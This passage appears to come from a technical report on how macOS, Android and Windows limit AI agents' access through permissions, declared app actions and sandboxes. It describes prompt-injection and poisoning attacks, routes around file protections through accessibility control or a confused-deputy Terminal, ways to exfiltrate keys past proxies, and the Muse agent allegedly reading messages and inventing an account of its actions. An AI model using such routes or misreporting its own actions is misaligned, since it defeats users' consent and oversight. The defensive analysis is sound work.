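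This combines the main advantages of both approaches but is harder to build. Existing standards can produce narrower tokens and record who acted for whom. They don't define the limits of a task, so the organisation has to write those limits and enforce them at every point where the agent acts. Silverlock also acknowledges that the standards work less well when one agent calls another, or when an agent works for several people.

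Permissions are harder to set when an agent takes instructions from several users in a group chat. For example, Alice is allowed to see the company's salary data and Bob is not. If the agent uses Alice's permissions to answer her question about salaries in the chat, Bob can read the answer too. If it uses only the permissions they share, it can't answer a question Alice was entitled to ask.

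## File access and app control on the Mac

On a Mac, an agent normally runs in its user's account, and macOS limits its access by checking which app is requesting data. If Alice starts a photo editor and an agent, both run as Alice, but macOS can let the editor read her Documents folder and block the agent. The check applies to all ordinary apps, so macOS doesn't have to identify which ones are agents. The weakness is that some permissions are very broad. One gives an app access to nearly all of a user's files, and another lets it operate other apps. In autumn 2026, after a dispute about an agent made by Meta, Apple began dividing both into smaller permissions.

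### How macOS decides whether an app may read a file

Apple calls this system Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). It took its current form in macOS Mojave in 2018. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) reported that apps would need the user's express consent to access the mail database, message history and Safari data. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, macOS has also required consent for apps to access Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive and network volumes since version 10.15.

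The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) describes what happens in macOS 26.4 when an app tries to read a file in one of these folders:

1. macOS passes the request to a background service called sandboxd.
2. The service asks TCC whether this app may have access.
3. TCC looks for an earlier approval in its database and checks the app's signature.
4. TCC replies, and sandboxd allows or refuses the request.

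If the user hasn't already decided whether that app can access that folder, macOS usually shows a prompt. Ordinary file permissions still apply, so even with the user's consent, the app can't read a file that the user's account can't read.

Users don't see a permission prompt when they choose a file themselves by double-clicking it, dragging it onto the app or picking it in the Open dialog. A separate system process displays the dialog, and the app never receives the list of files. The user's choice of a file also grants access to it, which is close to what Hardy wanted for the compiler. This helps little when an agent is supposed to find the files on its own.

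Command-line tools have no windows to ask for consent in, so TCC traces each one back to the app responsible for it. For a tool run in Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, the responsible app is usually Terminal itself. A developer who gives Terminal access to Documents therefore gives the same access to every command run there, including a coding agent and the tools it starts. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving Terminal with broad access for longer than necessary, because attackers trick people into pasting malicious commands into it.

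Another gap that matters for agents is that TCC protects only particular places. The Eclectic Light Company's *Explainer* (2025) lists the main ones, which don't include an ordinary folder of code in the user's home folder or the hidden folder where developers usually keep the keys to their servers. A coding agent can probably read both without triggering a permission prompt.

Second, TCC may not stop an app from writing files. The 2025 article describes consent for saving files as well as for reading them, but the same publication's 2026 article reports that a small test app could write to protected folders such as Documents with only the ordinary permissions. Allowing this makes some sense in a system designed to protect privacy, but an agent that misunderstands its task can do as much harm by overwriting a file as by reading it.

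### Full Disk Access

Full Disk Access lets an app read nearly all of a user's data, including mail and messages, without asking about each folder. The user has to turn it on for the app in System Settings. Backup programs are the standard example, since they have to read the files they copy. Bergmann (2026) explains in *macOS 27.3 Dev-Beta 2* that AI apps increasingly use the same permission. Agents such as Meta's Muse search documents, mail, messages and photos, and also edit files. An agent can't determine in advance which of these a request will involve. If Alice asks when her sister's train arrives, the answer may be in an email, a text message or a PDF.

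Attackers could also use Full Disk Access to get other permissions. macOS 27 moved the database where TCC records a user's decisions, and a developer quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* welcomed the move because attackers with Full Disk Access could no longer change the user's privacy settings.

### Reading and operating other apps

Apple built the accessibility interface for assistive technology such as screen readers and voice control. It lets one app read the text and buttons in another app's windows and press those buttons. An agent repeatedly reads the window, often with the help of a screenshot, has the model choose an action, and then clicks or types. This works even with apps whose makers never planned for agents, including those that offer no suitable actions through App Intents, Apple's system for offering such actions.

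An agent can also use the interface to get around file protections. If it can't open the Messages database, it may still be able to open the Messages app and read the conversations on the screen. Apple requires the user's permission for accessibility and for automation, a related system in which one app sends commands to another. This is partly to keep apps from using either one to get around other protections.

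Meta told reporters that users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice in a settings screen, before the agent Muse can work on their behalf on a Mac (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*).

In November, Reuters investigated how Muse had obtained information about messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *META’S NEW AI ASSISTANT UNEXPECTEDLY ACCESSED PRIVATE SIGNAL CHATS* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that Reuters confirmed Muse could read Signal chats on Macs through accessibility tools and screenshots, without breaking the encryption. iPhones blocked the attempts. Signal has to decrypt a message to display it, so encryption can't protect a displayed message from an app that can read the screen.

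### Tighter rules in macOS 27

Apple had been tightening these permissions before the dispute over Muse. Until macOS 27, an organisation's administrators could grant accessibility to an app on staff computers by sending out a settings profile, and employees saw no prompt. An Apple engineer, in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, quoted Apple's documentation as saying that macOS 27.0 removes this ability. (Golden Gate is Apple's name for macOS 27.)

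The replacement asks the employee for approval in a prompt that, according to Apple, shows the names of the organisation and the app and the organisation's reason for the request. If the employee chooses "Allow", all the organisation's default permissions take effect at once. If the employee chooses "Not Now", macOS asks about each permission separately.

Some developers of workplace software objected. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one company wrote that its security program needs the Accessibility permission to work, and that an employee could now refuse it. ("Agent" in the title means a background security program, not an AI agent.) Another developer pointed out that a program without windows has no good time to show a prompt. An Apple engineer replied that users were expected to be able to turn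 the permission off: "We really want the user to be in control here."

The rules were still changing during the summer tests. In the fifth beta, one developer found that macOS accepted an accessibility profile but did not apply it, while another found that the profile worked on a freshly reset Mac. A later tester got it to work, although the employee could still switch the permission off. The first developer also found that profiles could still grant Full Disk Access. Apple's approach is still quite different from that of Windows, where an administrator can force agent workspaces on for employees.

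The same betas gave the accessibility permission a broader name, "Device Control and Data Access". Administrators were complaining about its pop-ups by 13 August, when dmccluskey (2026) wondered in *New popups to manage, macos 27 beta 5 device control* why Apple had added them so late.

macOS used to prompt the user when an app tried to read data that the system stored for another developer's app. According to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS 27 denies this access by default without prompting, and the user can allow it only by finding the entry in the privacy settings. A user clicking quickly through an agent's setup therefore can't approve it by accident.

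### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Later that month Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read his private messages and uploaded the Messages database without his permission. Meta denied that this had happened without his consent.

Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, compares the two accounts. According to Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, Muse can read messages only if the user has both given it Full Disk Access and turned on the Messages connector in Muse. Aten says he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found it enabled in Muse's settings. In a second column, he seems to suggest that Muse could still read his messages after he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again. Heer found the sequence of events confusing.

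*Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) describes a developer's test of a Mac app that, like Muse, doesn't run in Apple's app sandbox. Reece added code to make the app open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to reach the database by having the app control Terminal, which can have Full Disk Access of its own. This would have made Terminal a confused deputy, but macOS showed a prompt for permission to control Terminal, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed. Jeff Johnson, another developer, tried to reproduce Aten's experience and concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

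This is good evidence that Muse did not break through the Mac's protection, although neither test could rule out an unknown flaw. Muse's own account was no help, because it first told Aten that it had read his notifications, a claim Reece says it made up.

Still, the tests don't show whether Aten agreed to let Muse read his messages. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, but the connector setting is part of Muse, and only Meta's software enforces it. Once a user turns on Full Disk Access, macOS lets the app open the Messages database even if the user has refused access to Messages inside the app. Aten could have turned on Full Disk Access but refused the connector, and he would have had to rely on Meta to respect the refusal. Turning Full Disk Access off later wouldn't remove anything Muse had already copied, which may explain why Muse seemed to keep its access.

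The press often reported Aten's version as fact, as in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. Reece thought technical evidence would do little to change people's minds, given Meta's record on privacy.

### Apple's notice of 2 October

Two days after Reece's test, Apple told developers that it would restrict Full Disk Access. *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access* (Gruber, 2026) reproduces the notice. Apple wrote that the permission exists to let backup apps work, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users' full understanding. It added that access to a communication app also affects the other people in the conversation, who aren't asked for permission. Granting Full Disk Access would in future require "very explicit user action", which Apple didn't describe.

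Apple named no companies. Gruber took the notice to be a response to Muse and similar agents, and worried that Apple would go too far. He uses several apps that couldn't work properly without Full Disk Access, and they would be much less useful if he had to approve every action. He hoped that expert users could accept a "sufficiently scary warning" and then keep working much as before. But he also saw why Apple might act. He estimates that there are around 150 million Mac users, most of them not technical. On an iPhone, people can agree to everything an app asks for and it still can't read their email or iMessages. Many expect the same protection on a Mac, so they click OK to each request without realising that they are giving the app access to almost the whole disk.

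Heer also thought Apple's description of Full Disk Access as a permission for backup apps was too narrow, since people also give it to disk utilities, design software and Terminal. Heer expected Apple to exempt Siri, its own assistant, which would make it harder for other companies' agents to compete. In macOS 27, Siri has access to an app unless the user excludes that app, whereas another company's agent has to request access. Heer didn't think Apple's motive was to protect Siri, but thought lawmakers rather than a platform's owner should set such rules.

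### The new permissions in macOS 27.3

Apple released the details with the second beta of macOS 27.3 on 16 November (MacRumors, *macOS 27.3 Warns Against Giving AI Apps Full Mac Control*, 2026). An app with the old "Device Control and Data Access" setting could view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any app, according to Apple's description, quoted in Hackett's *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (2026). The beta splits this setting in two and lets users narrow the access they give.

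| Access | macOS 27.2 | macOS 27.3 beta |
|---|---|---|
| Protected files | Full Disk Access, on or off for each app | Full Disk Access, or only the protected folders the user chooses |
| Control of other apps | "Device Control and Data Access", on or off for each app | "System & App Protection Override", for everything or only the apps the user chooses |
| Assistive technology | The same "Device Control and Data Access" setting | A separate "Accessibility" setting |
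| How long access lasts | Indefinitely | Indefinitely, or the app has to ask each time |

A user can now let an agent control Mail but not Messages. This moves Aten's kind of refusal from the agent's settings to the operating system, which can enforce it. Apple warns in a support document that if the user lets the app bypass the protections altogether, the app can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke (quoted in Viticci, 2026, *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*).

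The beta also shows a menu bar indicator when one app controls another through the new override, and the menu bar lists the apps that have Full Disk Access. The indicator could help a user notice an agent working in an app it shouldn't be using.

Choosing which apps an agent can control also has limits. An agent allowed to control Mail can presumably both read and send mail, even if the user only wants a summary of the inbox. An agent allowed to control a web browser can use any site where the user is signed in, so leaving Messages off the list does little to protect someone whose private conversations are on a website. It is unclear how the choice of apps affects an agent that also has permission to record the screen, which is one way Muse could read Signal.

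### Private Folders

In the third beta of macOS 27.3, Apple added an option called Private Folders. According to Pandey (2026), in *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*, it lets apps request access to specific sensitive folders instead of Full Disk Access.

*Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026) describes the prompt that macOS displays when an app requests access to the folder that holds the user's mail or messages. The prompt contains a warning that the app will be able to read, delete, change and export everything in the folder, including future messages. It also shows the number of emails or messages and the date of the oldest. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private* (Levytam, 2026) also reports that the prompt shows these counts. Network drives and removable disks have separate prompts.

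Users learn much more from a figure such as 40,000 emails than from the words "Full Disk Access". But they still have to grant access to the whole folder or none of it. Someone who wants an agent to find last week's invoice has to let it read and delete years of mail. macOS 27.3 was still in beta on 6 December, and Apple may change the feature before release.

### Exceptions for existing grants, backup and assistive apps

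The changes apply only to new requests, so permissions people have already granted remain valid, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). This avoids breaking a lot of software on the day of the update, but it leaves out the people Apple was most worried about. Someone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it will keep that setting and may never see the new explanation. Ma reports more than 10 million downloads of Muse by late November, although that figure isn't limited to Macs.

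Apple also makes an exception for disk backup apps that use Full Disk Access and assistive apps that use Accessibility, because they need broad access. Their developers can ask Apple for an entitlement, a right that becomes part of the app's signature and that users can't alter. New installations of apps with the entitlement behave as they did before 27.3, so the user simply allows or refuses access. Apps that Apple already knows about keep the old behaviour for now without an entitlement, and Apple has promised further details.

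This is sensible for a blind user's screen reader, which has to work in every app. It also means Apple decides which developers qualify. An agent that helps a disabled person operate a Mac could plausibly count as assistive technology, but the published rules are unclear about how Apple would treat one.

### How critics received the changes

Gruber's worst fears did not come true. After seeing the November changes, he wrote that they "add clarity and give users more, not less, control", Hackett reports. Viticci had feared that Apple would remove Full Disk Access, and was relieved that expert users could still give it to coding agents such as Codex and Claude after a few more clicks. He thinks the changes could help other companies' agents, because people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with the whole disk may trust them with a folder. That depends on the companies making agents that work with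 partial access, which Apple has told developers to prepare for.

Users of small utilities were less happy. Pogorelec quotes a tester who found the menu-bar reminder "super annoying", especially for window managers they had already approved, and several testers said they couldn't dismiss it. iTouch.hu's *Új Adatvédelmi Beállítások a macOS 27.3 Beta 2-ben* (2026) cites Scroll Reverser and Keyboard Maestro, which run all the time and so keep the indicator almost permanently visible. People will probably stop looking at an indicator that is always on. Viticci mentions reports of a Terminal command that turns it off.

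Heer's objection about Siri is still valid. Viticci notes that Siri has comparable access without going through the same permission process and doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. An email can contain a prompt injection whichever company's assistant reads it, so leaving Siri out isn't fully justified by the argument Apple can make, that people who buy a Mac already trust Apple with their data.

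### The website developer on a Mac

Suppose the developer from the earlier example keeps the website's repository in Documents and runs a coding agent in Terminal. The first time the agent reads a file in Documents, macOS may prompt the developer to give Terminal access to the folder. If the developer agrees, the agent can read the repository and everything else in Documents, and so can any other command run in Terminal. If the developer gave Terminal Full Disk Access years ago, macOS doesn't show the prompt, and updating to 27.3 won't change that.

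The new permissions would help the developer keep the agent out of Mail and Messages, but would do little to protect the production server. The key to the server and any copy of its configuration file on the Mac are probably in folders that TCC doesn't protect. Even if the developer moved both into a protected folder, the Mac's prompts don't offer a way to give the agent read-only access to the configuration. For that, the developer would have to change the file's ordinary permissions, which also apply to the developer, or run the agent's commands in a sandbox such as Apple's Seatbelt.

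## Letting apps offer actions instead of handing over the screen

When a Mac user lets an agent control an app, the agent can do nearly anything in it that the user could. Developers can offer narrower access by declaring particular actions, such as "create event", which an agent can call without controlling the screen. The operating system can then identify each requested action and allow, refuse or record it. Apple, Google and Microsoft each have a system for this, but in December 2026 all three still offered it to agents partly or wholly as a preview.

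### One message, sent both ways

Suppose Alice asks an agent to tell Bob that she'll be home late.

If the agent works through the screen, it opens her messaging app and takes a screenshot. The model finds Bob in the list of conversations and the agent clicks on his name. It takes another screenshot, finds the text box, types the message and clicks Send. The screenshots probably also show the latest messages from everyone else in the list, and any of those could contain a prompt injection.

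The operating system can check whether the agent may view and control the messaging app. After that, it mostly receives clicks and keystrokes. It may be able to read the label of the button the agent presses, but a button labeled "OK" can send a message or delete a conversation. In practice, a user who wants the agent to send Bob one message has to let it do anything in the app.

To declare an action, the app's developer registers it with the operating system. For example, a "send message" action takes a recipient and some text. The agent calls the action with Bob's name and the message. The system passes the call to the app, which sends the message and returns the result. The agent doesn't need a screenshot, so it doesn't see Alice's other conversations, though it may need a second action to look Bob up in her contacts.

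| What the system can check or record | Through the screen | Through a declared action |
|---|---|---|
| Which app the agent is using | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent is doing | Clicks, keystrokes and perhaps button labels | "Send message" |
| Who will get the message | Only by interpreting the screen | The recipient in the call |
| What the agent can see | Everything the app displays | What the action returns |
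| Whether Alice wants this | No | No, but it can ask her about this message to this person |

Attackers can still manipulate declared actions. *Secure your app*, a session from Apple's June 2026 developer conference, gives the example of a user who wants to message their mother, but a hidden instruction makes the model send the message to the attacker. Apple calls this data poisoning, because the attacker changes the details of an action. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the model chooses. A user might ask for a summary of an email, and the agent instead opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to the address.

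A short list of actions makes action poisoning harder, since an agent that can only send messages can't open a web page. The attacker can still change the recipient, but the recipient is now a separate value that the system can show Alice before the message goes out.

### App Intents and Siri

On Apple's platforms, the actions that apps declare are called App Intents. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents, Siri AI* (2026) compares them to the interfaces that programs use to call each other, but says Apple designed them to be called by the system, through features such as Siri, Spotlight and Shortcuts, rather than directly by other apps.

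Apple also publishes schemas, standard definitions of common actions such as deleting photos or setting a timer. When a developer's intent follows a schema, Siri's model can use that intent as a tool. The model determines when to call the intent and what inputs to give it.

At first, it wasn't clear what Siri AI, the version of Siri in Apple's version 27 releases, could do with actions that didn't fit any schema. In June, zulfishah raised the subject on Apple's developer forum in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, and another developer called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory". In July, 9to5Mac reported that a beta of Siri AI could check a Tesla's remaining charge through Tessie, an independent app, but apparently not through Tesla's own app.

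On 3 November, Apple opened Siri AI to custom actions from any app, as a developer preview in the 27.3 betas. Developers can also supply skills, which are written instructions for combining several actions. *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026) collects the announcement and reactions to it. Many developers were delighted, but one in Europe found it "vaguely insulting" because he had no prospect of using Siri AI on an iPhone in the EU.

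Most people can't use these custom actions yet. Levytam's *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (2026) reports that developers can test them internally now and submit them to the App Store starting in the spring. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) adds that the preview has daily limits and that Apple plans to charge for expanded use.

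### Confirming an action or unlocking the device

Apple's system assesses the risk of an intent before running it:

1. Siri's model chooses an intent and fills in its inputs.
2. The system looks up the risk data for the intent. Deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content all count as riskier.
3. It combines this data with the current state of the system.
4. If the risk is high, it asks the user to confirm.
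5. If the user declines, the app's code never runs.

Apple uses the example of a timer to show why the current state matters. Setting a timer looks harmless, but the model writes any label the timer has, and an attacker's hidden instruction could make it put further instructions there. When the user later asks Siri to list the timers, those instructions enter a new conversation that may be unrelated to the original attack. Apple concludes that it isn't safe to skip confirmation for timers altogether, but the system doesn't have to ask every time.

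Authentication protects against a different attacker, someone who picks up a locked phone and talks to Siri. A developer can require the user to unlock the device before an intent runs. Each schema has its own default rule, which the developer can make stricter, but an app that tries to weaken it won't build.

Developers have asked Apple for more control than this. In *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an exchange on the developer forum, Apple pointed to confirmations and the authentication policy. It said the system triggers them according to risk, but developers can also configure them "for certain situations". In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked for a standard way to mark an action as needing approval, a risk level that the system would respect, and a record of Siri's actions that the app could show its user. The developer also asked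 what happens when a job with several steps fails partway. An Apple engineer replied that the question belonged in another forum.

*Secure your app* answers some of these questions. Actions do have a risk level, but Apple sets it through the schema. That was reasonable in June, when the session dealt mainly with actions that adopt schemas. It is unclear how the system rates the custom actions that Apple allowed in November. These may include some of the riskiest actions, since a schema for deleting photos can't describe an app that unlocks doors or moves money in some unusual way. The session doesn't answer the questions about records and half-finished jobs.

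Developers who build their own agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework, a toolkit for using language models inside apps, have more direct control. They can write one function that runs before every tool call, and if that function raises an error, the tool doesn't run. Apple's example is an app that always asks before ordering tea. Apple recommends fixed checks like this as the baseline. It also suggests marking untrusted text so the model treats it as suspect, but warns that an attacker can write a prompt injection to defeat the marking.

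### AppFunctions on Android

Android's equivalent, AppFunctions, works on phones with Android 16 or later. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* explains that a developer labels the functions an app will offer, a software library lists them in a file, and Android adds them to an index. An assistant such as Gemini searches the index, picks a function and supplies the inputs. If the user says "Add Mom's birthday party to my calendar for next Monday at 6 PM", the assistant calls the calendar's "create event" function with a title and a start time.

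An app can call its own functions freely. To call another app's functions, it needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission, which Android grants only to authorised system assistants. Developers can write constraints into their app's description to guide the agent, but those work only if the model follows them. Google's overview doesn't describe anything like Apple's risk data for each action, so it seems to be largely up to the assistant whether to ask the user. Google says Gemini is designed to alert users before sensitive steps such as purchases.

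Google's *The Intelligent OS* reported in February 2026 that Gemini already had built-in support for calendar, notes and task apps on phones from several manufacturers. In May, the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini was in private preview, limited to testers Google chose. By the end of November, any developer could apply to join a developer preview. Until Google's platform publishes an app's functions, though, only that app's listed testers can use them with Gemini.

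Google has designed a separate way for assistants to use apps that offer no functions, by controlling the screen. According to Google's *Android Computer Control*, an assistant preinstalled by the phone's manufacturer can request a session with up to six apps. Android prompts the user for permission, then runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots of that display and simulates taps and typing on it. Android allows only one session at a time. The user can take over during a session, for instance to approve a payment.

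Unlike sharing a screen, this lets Alice keep using her phone and prevents the assistant from seeing whatever else she has open. But the apps still use their existing data and logins, whereas an agent in the Windows workspace has its own account. Android can limit the assistant to Alice's messaging app, but not to her conversation with Bob.

In August 2026, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still called Computer Control "upcoming". 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’* reported that an earlier test version of Android 16 contained a "Screen automation" permission for the Pixel 10.

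Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features* explains that a company's administrators can also turn AppFunctions off for a whole device, and that the system returns no data from apps in the work profile, which keeps company apps separate. On phones that a company fully manages, however, Android allows automation unless an administrator forbids it.

### Connectors on Windows

Windows uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI apps to tools and data. A program that offers actions through MCP is called a server, even when it runs on the user's PC. Microsoft calls these servers connectors and lists them in the On-Device Registry, where agents can look for them.

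Microsoft puts a software layer between the agent and the connector to handle consent, record-keeping and containment. Origin reverse-engineered the registry's software and found a database that stores users' decisions and a logging system that covers each interaction between agents' apps and connectors. Much of this was undocumented.

By default, a connector runs in its own session under a restricted agent account, so it needs the user's consent to open their files. Microsoft notes that the connector can still run programs in that session and use the internet.

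The file permission has a serious weakness, because Windows grants it to the host, the app the user talks to, and every connector the host uses gets the same access. Suppose Alice's assistant uses one connector to organise files and another to check the weather. She agrees to share her files because the first connector needs them. The weather connector can then read them too and send them over the internet.

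Containment also restricts what connectors can usefully do. A contained connector can't access the messaging app on Alice's desktop, so it would probably need its own way to sign in to the messaging service. A developer who needs the connector to run in the user's session has to distribute it without the usual Windows packaging. Microsoft hides connectors installed this way from agents unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors", which it provides for testing. A user who wants one particular connector to work may turn it on despite the warning in its name.

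The connector system entered public preview in November 2025, and Microsoft still labels its documentation as prerelease. An agent can also start an MCP server itself without using the registry, and then these protections apply only if the agent's maker adds them.

### When an app offers no suitable action

All of this depends on developers, who have to decide which actions to offer, describe them well enough for a model to choose correctly, and keep them working. Some have little reason to do this. A shop that makes money from advertising may prefer customers to browse its app, and a company with its own assistant may not want to help someone else's. Even a willing developer won't declare everything the app can do. TWiT's *Apple Unleashes Siri AI for All Apps* (2026), a podcast summary, mentions a cap of about 40 actions per app in Apple's preview.

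Google says it is developing screen control alongside AppFunctions because of the gaps in AppFunctions' coverage. Apple has also used screen control where nothing better exists. 9to5Mac reports that the Passwords app in iOS 27 can change a user's passwords by visiting websites and working through their pages. If it needs the one-time codes that sites send by message or email, it first asks for access to them, which is sensibly limited to the task and expires after a period that depends on how many passwords it has to change.

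Most agents that fall back on the screen don't have such a limit. If Alice lets an agent control her messaging app because one feature has no declared action, the agent can also send messages through the screen, and the system can't make it use the declared action instead. Declared actions therefore protect an app only to the extent that every other way into it is restricted.

### Actions that are still too broad

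Developers can also declare actions badly. One function in Apple's fictional tea app both posts a message to a public feed and returns the latest posts. An agent that only has to read the feed therefore needs permission to publish, and each time it publishes, it takes in text from strangers. Two separate functions would let the system allow reading and ask before posting.

A function that an app offers can expose more data than a task needs. In one of Google's examples, an assistant finds a noodle recipe that Lisa emailed by calling a function that searches the user's mail. The task requires only one email, but the function accepts any search, so a hijacked assistant could use it to look for bank statements. A narrower function would be less useful because the developer can't predict what people will want to find.

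Combinations of actions are even harder to control. Apple cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that an agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. A mail search provides the first two, and "send message" provides the third. A system that checks calls one at a time could approve both, because each may be reasonable by itself.

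### Who may call the actions

The company that owns the platform decides which agents can use declared actions. On Android, an independent agent that someone downloads doesn't get permission to call other apps' functions or to use Computer Control. On Apple's systems, Siri can call App Intents directly, but a rival's agent can't. A Mac user can still build a shortcut from some App Intents and let an agent run it.

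There is a decent security argument for this restriction, since an app that can call every other app's functions could read someone's mail and spend their money. But people who prefer another company's agent will still want it to send messages. On a Mac, the practical way to allow that is often to give the agent control of the app or the screen, which exposes far more than one declared action would. Barring independent agents from using declared actions can therefore make their users less safe, while protecting Siri and Gemini from competition.

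Windows is more open. Any developer can build an app that finds and uses registered connectors, if the user consents and the organisation's rules allow it. By default, though, the registry shows only connectors that meet Microsoft's packaging and signing requirements.

Even so, Microsoft has shifted its emphasis from connectors and the registry, which led an older version of its page for agent developers, *The secure, open platform for AI and agents*. The page now leads with execution containers and no longer mentions the registry. Coding agents may be part of the reason. The developer from the website example could use a connector to submit a proposed change to one repository, and the system could check which one. But the agent also has to build and test the site, which requires running commands that nobody can list in advance. A connector could offer "run command" as an action, with the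 command as its input, but the action's name would give the system very little information about what the command would do.

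## Sandboxes, from a confined process to a separate machine

A sandbox can limit what an agent's commands reach, even when nobody can list those commands in advance. The lightest sandboxes confine a single process on the user's computer and start in a few milliseconds, while the heaviest run the agent on a separate computer. Heavier sandboxes are generally harder to break out of, but the agent starts with fewer of the files, tools and logins it needs, so someone has to supply the rest.

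### One command in a Linux sandbox

Suppose the developer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a bug in the website, and Codex runs the tests. On Linux, it runs them through bubblewrap, a small open-source tool that builds a sandbox and starts the tests inside it.

Bubblewrap relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) shows what Codex asks bubblewrap to do:

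1. Make the whole disk visible to the command, but read-only.
2. Make the project folder writable.
3. Make the project's .git folder, which holds its version history, read-only again.
4. Hide the other processes on the computer.
5. Optionally, give the command a separate network namespace.
6. Run the command, and kill it if Codex exits.

The third step is there because the .git folder can contain hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If a test could add a hook, that hook would run outside the sandbox the next time the developer used Git.

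This is close to the rule the developer wanted for the production server. If the server's configuration is a file on the same computer, the tests can read it but not change it, even though the developer's account can do both. But the tests can also read the developer's mail and saved keys, which the task doesn't require.

The command can still make any system call, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one might let the command escape the sandbox. Codex therefore adds seccomp, which runs a small filter program at every system call. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, the filter receives the call's number and arguments, and its return value determines what the kernel does next. A filter can block calls that tests never need, such as the one that loads new code into the kernel. It can't reliably restrict access to files by path, because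 it receives only the memory address where the path is stored, and the program could change the path after the check.

Landlock, another part of the Linux kernel, can restrict access to file paths. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) describes its goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole file system or network. Any process can use it to restrict itself without an administrator's help. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that Codex normally uses bubblewrap and seccomp, and keeps Landlock as a fallback for systems where those two don't fully work. Other sandboxes use Landlock for most of their file rules.

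If the tests have to download a package, they need network access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses bubblewrap on Linux and gives each command a network namespace with no outside connection. The command can reach the network only through a socket, a channel between programs, that connects to a proxy running outside the sandbox. The download tool sends the proxy the name of the host it needs, and the proxy checks that name against a list of allowed domains. The proxy also refuses the connection if an allowed name leads only to the user's own computer.

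Programs that don't support proxies, including plain ssh and most database drivers, can't connect. This partly protects a production server elsewhere on the network. A sandboxed command could read the developer's key for the server but couldn't use plain ssh to log in with it. It could still send the key to an allowed website, and no list of allowed domains fully prevents this.

### Why child processes inherit the limits

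A test suite may start dozens of other programs, and the sandbox has to apply to all of them. On Linux, a new process begins as a copy of the one that started it and keeps its namespaces, Landlock rules and seccomp filters, which it can't loosen. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock LSM* explains that the kernel combines any new rules with the inherited ones, so new rules can only add restrictions.

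Programs such as sudo could undermine this because they gain administrator rights when they start. So before installing a seccomp filter, an ordinary process must set a flag that stops it and its descendants from gaining privileges that way.

A sandboxed command can still send requests to a program outside the sandbox, which isn't its child and so doesn't inherit its restrictions. Docker, which runs containers, has a background service that normally has administrator rights. Anthropic warns that a command with access to this service's socket effectively has access to the whole computer. The service then becomes a confused deputy, using its own rights to do things for the command that the sandbox would block the command from doing directly.

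### Seatbelt on the Mac

The Mac's equivalent, Seatbelt, comes with macOS. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts each command with a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules that matches the access the user has chosen. Claude Code also uses Seatbelt, and by default blocks all network connections except the one to its proxy.

Namespaces can show a process a different version of the disk, whereas Seatbelt leaves the disk as it is and refuses certain operations. Claude Code's option for masking a credential file therefore works differently on each system. On Linux, a sandboxed command reads a copy of the file with a placeholder instead of the secret, and the proxy inserts the real secret when it sends a request to an allowed host. On a Mac, the command can't read the file, so tools that depend on it stop working.

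By default, Claude Code's Mac sandbox also blocks Apple Events, the messages that Mac apps use to control each other. Without this block, a sandboxed command could launch another app outside the sandbox and act through it.

### Building a sandbox on Windows

Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited coding agents. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, recalls that in September 2025 Codex had no sandbox there, so users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. OpenAI looked at three Windows features and rejected them all:

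- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they need. Codex runs shells, package managers, build tools and whatever else a job calls for.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. It is a stronger barrier, but Codex has to work on the developer's actual files with the developer's tools, and Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels stop less trusted processes from writing to ordinary files. To let Codex write to a repository, OpenAI would have had to mark the repository as less trusted, which would have let every other less trusted process write there too.

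OpenAI's first version used a restricted access token instead. With this token, Windows allows a write only if both the user's account and an extra identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission. Codex gave this identity write access to the project folder and denied it access to places like .git.

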